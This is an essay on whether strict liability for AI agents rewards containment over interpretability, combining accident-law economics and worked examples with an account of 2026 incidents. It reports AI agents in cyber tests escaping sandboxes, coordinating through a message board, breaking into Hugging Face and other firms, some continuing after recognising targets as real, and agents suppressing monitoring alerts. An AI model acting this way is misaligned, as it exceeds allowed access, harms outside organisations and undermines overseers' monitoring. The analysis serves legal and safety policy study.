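# Does strict liability for the actions of AI agents reward containment over understanding?

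## Liability rules and the ways a firm can make an AI agent safer

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm must pay for it, however careful they were. Courts and legislatures have long applied this rule to blasting, keeping wild animals and certain faulty products. Some legal scholars now want to extend it to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. If an agent broke into a stranger's computers, the firm behind it would owe the stranger compensation, even if the firm had taken every precaution known at the time and had no idea the agent would do this.

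Supporters of strict liability expect firms to spend more on safety if they must pay for the harm their AI agents cause. A firm can spend that money in different ways. It can contain an agent by limiting what the agent can reach or do, which does not require knowing why the agent acts. It can try to understand why the agent behaves as it does and when it would behave dangerously. It can also leave the agent alone and buy insurance. A court applying strict liability does not consider which of these the firm chose or how much it knew. Because understanding its agents would not help it in court, a firm may stop paying for that work and spend the money on stronger containment.

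Under strict liability, a firm avoids the same damages whether it prevents a break-in by understanding its AI agent or by containing it, so the rule does not by itself favour containment. If strict liability does favour containment in practice, the reason must be something else, such as the price of each method, who ends up paying, the size of the harm relative to the firm's assets, or the limits on what an insurer can check.

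### When the law makes someone pay

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people claim money, called damages, from whoever harmed them, even if the two had no contract. It compensates victims and also deters harm, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

Under negligence, the ordinary rule, the victim must prove that the firm took less than reasonable care and that this lapse caused the loss. Judges and juries measure reasonable care by what a sensible firm would have done given the risks it knew of or should have known of, so the firm's knowledge matters a great deal to the case. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove a lack of care, but must still prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm. The defendant can still argue that the victim brought the harm on himself. Writers on AI often call strict liability "no-fault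 liability", a phrase lawyers tend to keep for public compensation funds such as New Zealand's accident scheme, which pays injured people without a lawsuit.

The best-known source of strict liability is an English case, *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Rylands, a mill owner, hired competent contractors to build a reservoir. They came across old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them. When the reservoir filled, the water burst through the shafts and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had to pay even though he had not been careless and did not know that the shafts were there. The judges held that a person who brings on to his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". The House of Lords narrowed the rule in 1993, in a case about a tannery whose solvent had seeped into a water company's borehole. The owner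 now pays only for a kind of damage that people in general could reasonably have foreseen, and what that particular owner had found out makes no difference.

American courts apply a rule derived from *Rylands* to what they call abnormally dangerous activities. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, puts an activity in that class if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Blasting with dynamite is the textbook example.

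Under the old common-law rule, a dog's owner pays for a bite without proof of carelessness only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was dangerous. The owner could learn this from an earlier bite or a habit of lunging at visitors. An owner who never sees the dog with strangers doesn't learn of the danger and so avoids strict liability, though a court may still find that owner negligent. California and many other American states have since passed statutes that make owners pay for bites regardless of what they knew. Keepers of wild animals could never use ignorance as an excuse, so a tiger's owner pays even for its first attack. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, reports that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil puts developing the most advanced AI in the same class as keeping wild animals, which would make developers pay for damage no matter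 how careful they had been.

Product liability is less strict in practice than it looks on paper. The seller of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, and the law recognises defects of manufacture, design and warning. A car that leaves the factory with a badly welded axle has a manufacturing defect, and the maker pays however good its quality control was. Software rarely has this kind of defect because every copy is the same, so a claim about an agent would usually concern its design or warnings. To prove a design defect in most American states, a victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The court then weighs the cost of the alternative against the harm it would have avoided, which is nearly the same test it would apply in a negligence case. Claims about warnings likewise depend on which risks the seller could foresee and what a reasonable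 seller would have told the buyer.

An employer is also liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. This liability is strict for the employer, but it requires that the employee did something wrong, and an AI agent is not a legal person that can be at fault. According to Slabe, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would close this gap by treating an AI system's conduct as the firm's own wherever the firm controls the system and benefits from what it does.

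Strict liability for AI agents is still mostly a proposal. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in AI.

### Four things a firm can buy

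A software company might use an agent to find and repair faults in its customers' programs. The company could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited access to outside systems. The agent would work on a copy of the customer's program inside a virtual computer with no internet connection, so any damage would stay inside the sandbox. Sandboxing can work without a theory of why the agent might misbehave, provided the isolation holds.

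Capability restriction means removing an ability, blocking it, declining to release it, or releasing it to fewer users. The company could stop the agent from installing its repairs, so that a human engineer has to install them. The developer, the firm that trained the underlying model, could train it to refuse to write attack code, or could decline to release the model's most skilled version. Every such restriction makes the agent less useful; having an engineer install the repairs, for example, takes up time that the agent was meant to save.

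Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers could record the numerical activity inside the model while it works and look for a pattern that appears when the model classifies a computer as a real company's, but not when it classifies the computer as part of an exercise. If the pattern proved reliable, the firm could halt an agent that was about to attack a machine it had classified as real, without stopping other agents. An unreliable pattern could do harm if the firm trusted it and loosened the sandbox.

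A liability insurer charges the company a premium and pays the damages the company owes to others, up to a limit. If the agent erased a customer's records, the insurer would compensate the customer. The policy does not by itself make the agent safer, but the insurer may require certain precautions before it will cover the company or charge it less.

AI companies also use measures that do not fit neatly into any of these categories. They retrain models that misbehave. They also use automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and raise an alarm. Such a monitor gives some understanding of what an agent is doing, but it relies on the agent's written reasoning rather than the underlying computations. Its practical use is to stop the agent, as containment does.

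### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran them in sandboxes and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that agents stuck on those 198 began looking for answers elsewhere. They found ways to leave messages for one another, although the company had meant them to work alone, and they exploited flaws in supporting software to reach the internet. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the solutions. According to Slabe, an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that around 1,200 agents had used the message board and around 700 had taken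 part in the attack.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials to the company's messaging platform. According to Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the only customer assets they reached were solutions to the tests, stored in five datasets. The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its involvement on 21 July and added a week later that the models had also entered four accounts on four outside services.

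The disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models reached the internet without forcing their way out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests, had left the test machines connected. Claude had been told that they had no connection. In the most serious case, the model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, which allowed it to take credentials from a security company. One older model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the newest of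 the three models stopped when it reached that conclusion.

Meta disclosed its incident in the first week of August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta did not name the victim. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, writes that the exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and that the model stopped once it identified its targets as real. The model reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

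The known harm is mostly exposed data, stolen credentials and cleanup work, and it is hard to find anyone who has paid for it. Hugging Face did not sue. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for computing power worth $100 million and the full record of what the agents did, and that OpenAI had not publicly committed to either. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face's security teams special access to its models. Slabe points out that a company that does not sue may still have recovered its losses out of public view, so a private settlement is possible here too.

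Neither the lawsuits nor the bills that the incidents prompted in Congress came from the victims. On 29 September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to order OpenAI to stop gaining access to other people's computers without permission. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued as well. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responds, in a statement printed in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026),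 that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. The state frames its case in terms of fault, alleging that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous technology without adequate safeguards. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

Much would depend on which rule a court applied. In a negligence case, OpenAI could argue that it had tested the sandbox beforehand and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Hugging Face could answer with OpenAI's own findings. The company already used chain-of-thought monitors elsewhere but did not run them on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, an internal team had also seen an agent using the message board and reaching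 the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July never understood the significance of this. Under something like the dog rule, the May sighting would be the first bite, and the lawyers would fight over whether the company "knew" what one of its teams had seen. Under something like *Rylands*, none of this would matter, because OpenAI kept a thing likely to do mischief and it escaped.

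Existing forms of strict liability fit less well than that comparison suggests. The American rule on abnormally dangerous activities covers physical harm, and it is not obvious that stolen credentials count. Product liability falls on sellers, and the model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In the other companies' cases, a court would also have to decide how to divide the damages between the AI company and Irregular.

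Without waiting for a court, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype, built more isolated sandboxes, cut back internet access, extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, and began training its models to stop when a task is impossible. It also studied why the agents had behaved as they did, and named causes such as their persistence on unsolvable tasks and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. The company gained this kind of understanding by reading what the agents had written and done. It does not list interpretability in the strict sense among its remedies. Some of the easiest measures were very effective. For example, running the models with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. These changes do not isolate the effect of liability, because customers,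 regulators and the press were also pushing OpenAI in the same direction.

### Two opposed predictions

Soon after OpenAI's July disclosure, an online commentator proposed that anyone who deploys an AI model should be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. The commentator argued that safety rules work best when the party most able to prevent a harm bears full responsibility for it, regardless of fault. A firm that can escape liability by showing it was careful will spend money on procedures and paperwork that make it look careful, whereas a firm that pays in every case gains only by reducing the harm. The commentator expected AI companies to respond by investing significantly more in safeguards and interpretability.

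The proposal covered both criminal and civil liability, and it would have had courts examine the AI's intent for crimes that require intent. Some readers objected that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay the medical bills, but that nobody would treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Others doubted that a jury would ever find that an AI had intended anything. These objections don't apply to the civil half of the proposal. Its weak point is the assumption that safeguards and interpretability will grow together. A firm that gains only by reducing harm has a reason to choose the cheapest way to reduce it, and the proposal doesn't show that interpretability would be cheaper than a better sandbox for the same reduction in harm.

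This prediction conflicts with a warning that liability can discourage firms from investigating their own models at all, because what a firm discovers may later help a plaintiff. California's complaint gives the warning some support, since it uses findings that OpenAI itself looked for and published. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

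This warning applies most directly to negligence, where proof that a firm knew of a danger can decide the verdict. One reader of the online proposal therefore counted it in favour of strict liability, reasoning that if the firm must pay either way, records of worrying test results don't increase what it owes. Anthropic's review complicates that argument. The affected organisations had not detected the intrusions and learned of them because Anthropic searched for them and told the organisations. A victim who does not know who broke in cannot sue under any rule, so a firm that searches its own records may prompt claims that nobody would otherwise have made, and strict liability would make those claims easier to win.

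## The basic model: strict liability pays for whatever prevents harm most cheaply

The standard economic model of accidents can settle part of this disagreement. It predicts how much an injurer will spend on safety under each liability rule, and it extends easily to a firm that can spend on containment, understanding, or both.

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, developed much of the theory. His *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) begins with accidents that only the injurer can prevent, such as a plane crashing into a building. In his example, an accident costs the victim 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if the injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size), which comes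 to 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. Moderate care is therefore best for society, although high care would prevent more accidents. An injurer who must pay for every accident faces the same three totals, so he chooses moderate care out of self-interest. If he never had to pay, he would take no care.

### Spending on containment and on understanding

Let c be the money an AI firm spends on containing an agent, including the value of the work that the agent can no longer do. Let u be the money it spends on understanding the agent. The probability that the agent harms an outsider is p(c, u), which falls as either kind of spending rises, and H is the size of the harm. Under strict liability the firm pays for its precautions and also for the harm, so it chooses c and u to minimise

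c + u + p(c, u)H.

One more dollar of containment adds a dollar to the firm's costs and lowers its expected damages by the drop in probability times H. The firm keeps buying containment until the last dollar saves exactly a dollar in expected damages, and it treats understanding the same way. In symbols, the firm stops where

−(∂p/∂c)H = 1 and −(∂p/∂u)H = 1.

Here ∂p/∂c is the change in the probability of harm from one more dollar of containment with u fixed, and ∂p/∂u is the change from one more dollar of understanding with c fixed. Both are negative, which explains the minus signs. For a $50 million harm, spending another $1 million on either precaution is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of harm by more than two percentage points.

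Society's costs are the precautions, c + u, and the harm that outsiders can expect to suffer, p(c, u)H. Damages cancel out because the victim gains what the firm loses. Society's total cost is therefore the same sum that the firm minimises, so the two conditions for the best choice are the same for both, and neither condition favours containment or understanding. Even if the firm can only pick from a short list of sandboxes and tests, the option that minimises its costs also minimises society's.

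The firm may still spend its whole safety budget on containment. If each extra $1 million of containment removes a fifth of the remaining risk, and each extra $1 million of understanding removes a tenth, the firm will buy no understanding, and society would not want it to. Each precaution can also reduce the value of the other. If a sandbox has already cut the chance of a $50 million harm from 10% to 1%, perfect understanding could save at most another $500,000 in expected damages. But understanding can also make containment cheaper, since a firm that knows which tools an agent tends to misuse can block only those. An outsider can't tell whether a firm spends nothing on interpretability because containment is the better option or because a badly designed rule led it to choose containment.

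In the standard model, strict liability seems to encourage understanding more than negligence does in one respect. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that a strictly liable firm still chooses the socially best care when care has several components. He adds that negligence fails for any component a court cannot observe, because the court cannot include it in the standard of care. His example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, and in his dictionary entry on the subject, Shavell (2008), *liability for accidents*, he gives research and development as another. Suppose a court can see an agent's sandbox but cannot judge the firm's interpretability research. Under negligence, a firm with a good sandbox then owes nothing, so further research cannot lower its damages. A strictly liable firm owes less if the research reduces harm, even if no court can assess that research.

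### What has to be true for the result to hold

The model requires the firm to pay for the full harm whenever its agent causes any. This happens only if the victim notices the harm, finds out who caused it and sues, and the firm has enough money to pay. The organisations that Claude models broke into, for example, had not noticed the intrusions. Shavell notes that higher damages can make up for cases that never reach court. If victims trace only one intrusion in four to the firm responsible, a court would have to award four times the harm to keep the firm's expected payment equal to the harm it causes. Higher damages don't help when the firm has run out of money.

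Liability makes the firm pay for harm, but the firm must also bear all the other costs and receive all the other benefits of each precaution it pays for. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on somebody else a spillover. A restriction that makes an agent less useful to customers meets this condition if the firm's revenue falls by as much as the agent's value to them. The condition fails for a discovery about why agents misbehave if rival firms can use it for free, because they then receive some of the benefit.

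The model assumes that courts correctly judge the size of the harm and who caused it. Shavell gives the example of a polluting firm in an area where some people would have had cancer anyway. If a court made the firm pay for every cancer case, the firm might give up production that is worth more than the harm it does. A court that blamed an AI firm for every intrusion at a company its agent had visited would make the same mistake. The model also leaves out legal fees. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.

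Finally, the firm must be risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. In Shavell's example, a risk-neutral person treats a 10% chance of owing $100,000 as equivalent to owing $10,000 for certain. A firm that fears ruin would pay more than $10,000 to avoid that risk, so liability would deter it more than it would deter a risk-neutral firm.

Victims can take precautions too. Hugging Face, for example, could influence how hard its servers were to break into. But victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. Courts can address this by refusing or reducing damages when the victim was careless. The model treats the number of agents the firm deploys as fixed, although strict liability affects that number too.

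### Understanding as information

The function p(c, u) leaves out an important difference between the two precautions. A sandbox lowers the chance of harm by itself, but knowing that an agent is dangerous lowers it only if the firm then acts differently, for example by containing that agent while releasing others. Understanding is therefore valuable as information, to the extent that it improves the firm's decisions.

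Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, work this out for an injurer whose activity may be either safe or dangerous. The injurer knows the odds, π_S for safe and π_D for dangerous, but not which case applies. If he stays ignorant, he has to choose one compromise level of care, m. If he learns the answer in time, he can choose the best level for each case, x_S or x_D. Let a_S(x) be the total of care and expected harm when the activity is safe and he takes care x, and let a_D(x) be the same total when it is dangerous. On average, the information saves

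π_S[a_S(m) − a_S(x_S)] + π_D[a_D(m) − a_D(x_D)].

Neither bracket can be negative, because x_S and x_D are the cheapest choices in their own cases. A strictly liable firm pays for both the care and the harm, so it receives the entire saving to society. It will therefore pay for information up to exactly what the information is worth to society.

This result comes from Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, Shavell found that injurers under strict liability acquire the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle go on to show that insurance can change the firm's incentive to learn. Shavell's result answers the simplest version of the worry that strict liability discourages understanding. Although a strictly liable firm cannot use its knowledge as a defence, that knowledge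 can help it avoid paying damages on dangerous agents and restricting safe ones needlessly. Information can only affect decisions the firm has not yet made. OpenAI's study of why its agents attacked Hugging Face could not undo the attack, but it could improve the company's next set of tests.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a firm is about to deploy an agent that has a 10% chance of being hazardous. A hazardous agent will do $50 million of harm to outsiders unless the firm contains it, while a safe one will do none. Containment always works and costs $4 million, mostly in lost usefulness.

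Without further information, the firm contains the agent, because containment costs $4 million and expected damages are $5 million (a 10% chance of $50 million). Nine times out of ten, it spends the $4 million containing an agent that would have done no harm.

Now suppose the firm can buy an inspection, an interpretability test that tries to tell a hazardous agent from a safe one. The inspection catches a share s of hazardous agents and never raises a false alarm. The firm contains the agent after an alarm and releases it after a clear result. An alarm has probability 0.1s and leads to $4 million of containment, which adds 0.4s to the expected cost in millions of dollars. The inspection misses a hazardous agent with probability 0.1(1 − s), and each miss costs $50 million, which adds 5(1 − s). The total is 5 − 4.6s. Containing every agent costs 4, so the inspection is worth

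4 − (5 − 4.6s) = 4.6s − 1.

A perfect inspection is worth $3.6 million, and one that catches 70% of hazardous agents is worth $2.22 million. A strictly liable firm would pay up to these amounts, and society should be willing to pay the same. False alarms would lower them. If the 70% inspection also flagged 10% of safe agents, the firm would spend an average of $0.36 million on needless containment, and the inspection would be worth $1.86 million.

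In this example, outsiders are less safe with the inspection than if the firm contained every agent. When the firm relies on the 70% inspection, it releases a hazardous agent 3% of the time, and expected harm rises from zero to $1.5 million. The firm accepts this because it saves $3.72 million on containment. Under the model, this is an improvement because the victims receive full compensation. People who doubt that money can fully make up for the harm would want the firm to contain more agents than the model's optimum.

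How much the firm will pay for understanding depends heavily on the price of containment. The table shows the same example with only that price changed.

| Cost of containment | Choice without an inspection | Share an inspection must catch to be worth anything | Value of a 70% inspection | Value of a perfect inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | Contain | More than 82% | Nothing | $0.9m |
| $2m | Contain | More than 63% | $0.36m | $1.8m |
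| $3m | Contain | More than 43% | $1.29m | $2.7m |
| $4m | Contain | More than 22% | $2.22m | $3.6m |
| $6m | Release | Any share | $3.08m | $4.4m |

When containment costs only $1 million, a firm has no reason to rely on an inspection that misses three hazardous agents in ten, because containing every agent costs less than the misses would. Some containment measures are probably very cheap, such as giving OpenAI's test models the same standing instructions as its public product. Interpretability is worth most when containment is expensive, for example when an agent needs wide access to outside systems to be useful.

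### Why a weak inspection can be worth nothing

With containment at $4 million, acting on an inspection that catches 20% of hazardous agents has a value of 4.6 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.08. The firm would ignore the result and contain every agent, so the inspection is worth nothing. An inspection has value only if it catches more than 1/4.6, or about 22%, of hazardous agents.

The firm should release an agent only if the chance that it is hazardous is below 8%, because 8% of $50 million is the $4 million that containment costs. Before any inspection, that chance is 10%. A clear result from the inspection that detects 20% of hazardous agents lowers it only to about 8.2%, so the firm still contains the agent. A clear result from the inspection that detects 70% lowers it to about 3.2%, so the firm releases the agent. Flagging an agent as hazardous saves the firm no money, because it would have contained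 that agent anyway.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a general form of this result in 1984, showing that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has no marginal value. If more information eventually becomes useful, its value must rise at an increasing rate for a while, whereas economists usually expect each extra unit of a good to be worth less than the one before. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why this happens when a person has only a few actions to choose from. Each action is best over a range of beliefs, so information that barely moves the person's belief cannot change the action unless the belief starts at the edge of a range.

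Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, note that buyers of information, unlike buyers of most goods, therefore do not buy small quantities, and that their demand can jump when the price changes slightly. Suppose the price of an inspection is proportional to the share of hazardous agents it catches. If an inspection that catches all of them costs $3.5 million, the firm buys it. If it costs $3.7 million, the firm buys no inspection. The firm never chooses one that catches only half, whatever the price. A small fall in the price of sandboxes or a small rise in the cost of interpretability could thus end a firm's spending on understanding.

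The theorem has exceptions, and they affect which kinds of interpretability research are profitable. Chade and Schlee describe a signal that rarely appears but proves which state of affairs is true when it does. An alarm that never goes off falsely is a signal of this kind. If containment cost $6 million, the firm would release agents by default, and an inspection that caught only 10% of hazardous ones would be worth $0.44 million, because every alarm would change the firm's decision.

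A firm that contains by default gets the same benefit from an inspection that can prove some agents safe. If containment again costs $4 million, and an inspection clears only a tenth of the safe agents but never a hazardous one, the firm could release 9% of its agents without any risk and save $0.36 million on average. This firm therefore gains from even a very weak proof of safety, but not from a weak detector of danger. Searching for the internal pattern that appears when a model is about to attack a real computer is an attempt to build a detector. Failing to find the pattern is weak evidence of safety until the firm knows that the search would catch a good share of dangerous agents.

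Radner and Stiglitz recognised that their result depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far a test moves beliefs on average, and lets the buyer choose the most useful test that moves them by a given amount. Under these assumptions, even a small amount of information has positive value. If the buyer instead gets the least useful such test, a small amount is almost always worthless.

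A firm can still have reason to fund research whose early results fall below the threshold for use. Suppose a research programme has a one-in-four chance of producing the 70% inspection, and the firm plans to deploy 20 agents like the one in the example. Ignoring the cost of waiting, the programme is worth a quarter of 20 × $2.22 million, or $11.1 million, even if its first prototypes catch almost nothing. A firm that judged each prototype by what it saved that year would abandon the programme too soon under any liability rule.

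### The same inspection under negligence

Under negligence, the value of an inspection depends on how courts treat a firm that relied on one. Without an inspection, reasonable care in the example means containing the agent, because $4 million of containment prevents $5 million of expected harm. A firm that does so spends $4 million and owes no damages.

Courts might require containment whatever an inspection found. A firm that always complied would spend $4 million with or without the inspection, so the inspection would be worth nothing to it. A court could enforce this requirement with an injunction, which both lawsuits against OpenAI request. If the court relied on ordinary damages instead, a firm that released an agent after a clear result from the 70% inspection would break the standard but pay only if harm followed. Its expected damages would be about $1.6 million, well below the cost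 of containment. A firm that cared only about money would therefore break the standard and value the inspection at $2.22 million, just as under strict liability. To make containment cheaper, the court would have to award more than $124 million for a harm of $50 million.

Courts might instead excuse any firm that released its agent after a clear inspection result. The firm would then pay only for containment after an alarm, which costs 0.4s on average, and the inspection would be worth 4 − 0.4s to it. Under this rule, the 70% inspection is worth $3.72 million to the firm but saves society only $2.22 million. The $1.5 million difference is the expected harm from hazardous agents that the inspection missed, which the victims now bear.

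A useless inspection that clears every agent is worth $4 million to the firm, even more than a perfect one, because alarms cost the firm money and this inspection never raises any. Society loses $1 million per agent, because it saves $4 million on containment but suffers $5 million in expected harm. The online commentator feared that a negligence rule would lead to this behaviour.

A more demanding court would excuse the firm only if a sensible person would have relied on the inspection. In the example, the inspection would have to catch at least 22% of hazardous agents. The firm would no longer choose a useless inspection, but its best choice would be one that barely passes, which is worth about $3.9 million to it. Any improvement beyond that would lead to more alarms and more containment, while the benefit would go to the victims.

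If courts judge firms by what they actually knew, a firm may also prefer not to learn about a risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Shavell concluded in 1992 that this version of negligence gives firms too little incentive to learn about risk. In the example, suppose containment costs $6 million. A firm that hasn't inspected its agent can then reasonably release it, because containment would cost more than the $5 million of expected harm, and the firm owes nothing if the agent turns out to be hazardous. If the firm buys the 70% inspection, it must contain the agent after each alarm. This costs it $0.42 million on average and brings it no benefit, so it would refuse the inspection even if it were free. Society would gain $3.08 million from the same inspection. A strictly liable firm would receive that gain itself, so it would buy the inspection at any lower price.

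Shavell found the opposite problem, that firms spend too much on learning, when courts expect the care a fully informed firm would take even if the information costs more than it is worth. An informed firm can meet the standard exactly and leave any remaining harm to the victims, while an uninformed firm risks falling short and paying for all the harm. Kaplow and Shavell reach a similar conclusion in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (1992) about firms that ask lawyers what they would owe for a future act. When lawyers describe liability as a court should determine it, firms buy the right amount of advice under strict liability and too much under negligence. When lawyers predict courts' mistakes, firms buy too much under both rules.

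Negligence can match strict liability if courts treat a failure to obtain worthwhile information as careless in itself, or if they require the care that a firm would take after learning as much as was worth learning. Either approach would be hard for a judge to apply in an AI case, because the judge would need to know which interpretability tests existed when the firm released the agent, what they cost, and what share of hazardous agents each would have detected. The firm may be the only party with the data to estimate that share, and it may not have run the tests.

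## Why strict liability encourages restricting what agents can do

The basic model took the number of agents as given and covered only how carefully a firm would run them. A firm also decides how many agents to deploy, for which customers, with which abilities and how soon. Under strict liability it pays for the harm that follows from those decisions too, whereas under negligence a firm that has met the standard of care pays for none of it.

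### How carefully and how much

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) separated the level of care from the level of activity. For a driver, care includes watching the road and driving at a safe speed, while activity is the number of miles driven. Careful drivers still sometimes hit pedestrians, so every extra mile adds some expected harm. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for those accidents and ignores them when deciding whether to make a trip. Under strict liability, he pays for them, so he drives only when the trip is worth the risk to other people.

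Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives an example in which careful driving costs the driver $50 a trip and still leaves $70 of expected harm. Society gains only from trips worth more than $120 to the driver, but under negligence he takes any trip worth more than $50. Strictly liable taxi drivers add the expected harm to their fares, so passengers take fewer rides. An AI firm could likewise raise the price of its agents.

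The two rules differ in this way only if some danger remains after the firm has taken reasonable care. In the worked example, containment always works. If it costs $4 million and courts require it, the firm contains the agent under either rule and no harm remains. Now suppose containment costs $6 million, so reasonable care doesn't require it, and the agent would earn the firm $3 million. Under negligence, the firm deploys the agent uncontained and keeps the $3 million, while outsiders bear the $5 million. Under strict liability, the firm withholds the agent, and society is $2 million better off than under negligence.

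Courts could in theory close this gap by making the amount of activity part of reasonable care, but Shavell doubts they can. A judge would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, which requires far more information than deciding whether somebody was speeding.

Strict liability has the opposite weakness, because victims who expect compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can give both sides the right level of activity. Strict liability is the better choice when controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's. This is plausibly the case for agents that break into strangers' computers, because keeping data on a connected server is a routine part of running a business.

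### Restriction as a lower level of activity

An AI firm can reduce its activity in more ways than a driver can. It can withhold an ability from its agent, admit only some users, or delay a release. Each of these lowers expected harm by reducing how much work the agent does, even if the agent is just as likely as before to misbehave on any given task.

Firms already do all three. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, describes several cases in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some dangerous topics. OpenAI asks users to verify their identity if they want to use its models for high-risk cybersecurity work. Neither company needed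 strict liability to take these steps, so the rule would strengthen an existing motive.

Some of these restrictions could equally count as care or as reduced activity. The label makes no difference to the economics because, as Shavell points out, the level of activity matters here only because courts leave it out of the standard of care. They also leave out interpretability research that they cannot judge, so strict liability gives a firm more reason than negligence does both to restrict an agent and to inspect it.

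### Whether negligence already discourages dangerous releases

How much strict liability adds depends on whether a court could find a firm negligent for deciding to build or release a dangerous model. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects that it could not. When the driver of an SUV runs over a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have served. Weil thinks courts in an AI case would similarly ask whether the company had used well-established safety practices, not whether anyone should have built such a system when so little is known about making it safe. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that current science cannot predict or prevent some harmful behaviour. A victim of that behaviour would lose a negligence case because the court could not identify a reasonable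 precaution that the firm had failed to take.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a careless way to run an AI company. Courts have accepted that simply engaging in an activity can be negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they should not play it there.

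Judges do dismiss some claims of this kind, as they would if a pedestrian's family argued that a driver should not have taken the scenic route. Ramakrishnan attributes this partly to social norms that tolerate the ordinary risks of driving, and sees no such norm for releasing an AI system that may behave dangerously. Jurors would hear a broad instruction about what a reasonably careful person would do. A developer would risk punitive damages if it told them that it had released a dangerous model because it had no way to reduce the danger.

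Ramakrishnan also searched for a case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This suggests that their lawyers don't expect the first defence to work, though it doesn't show how a judge would rule on it.

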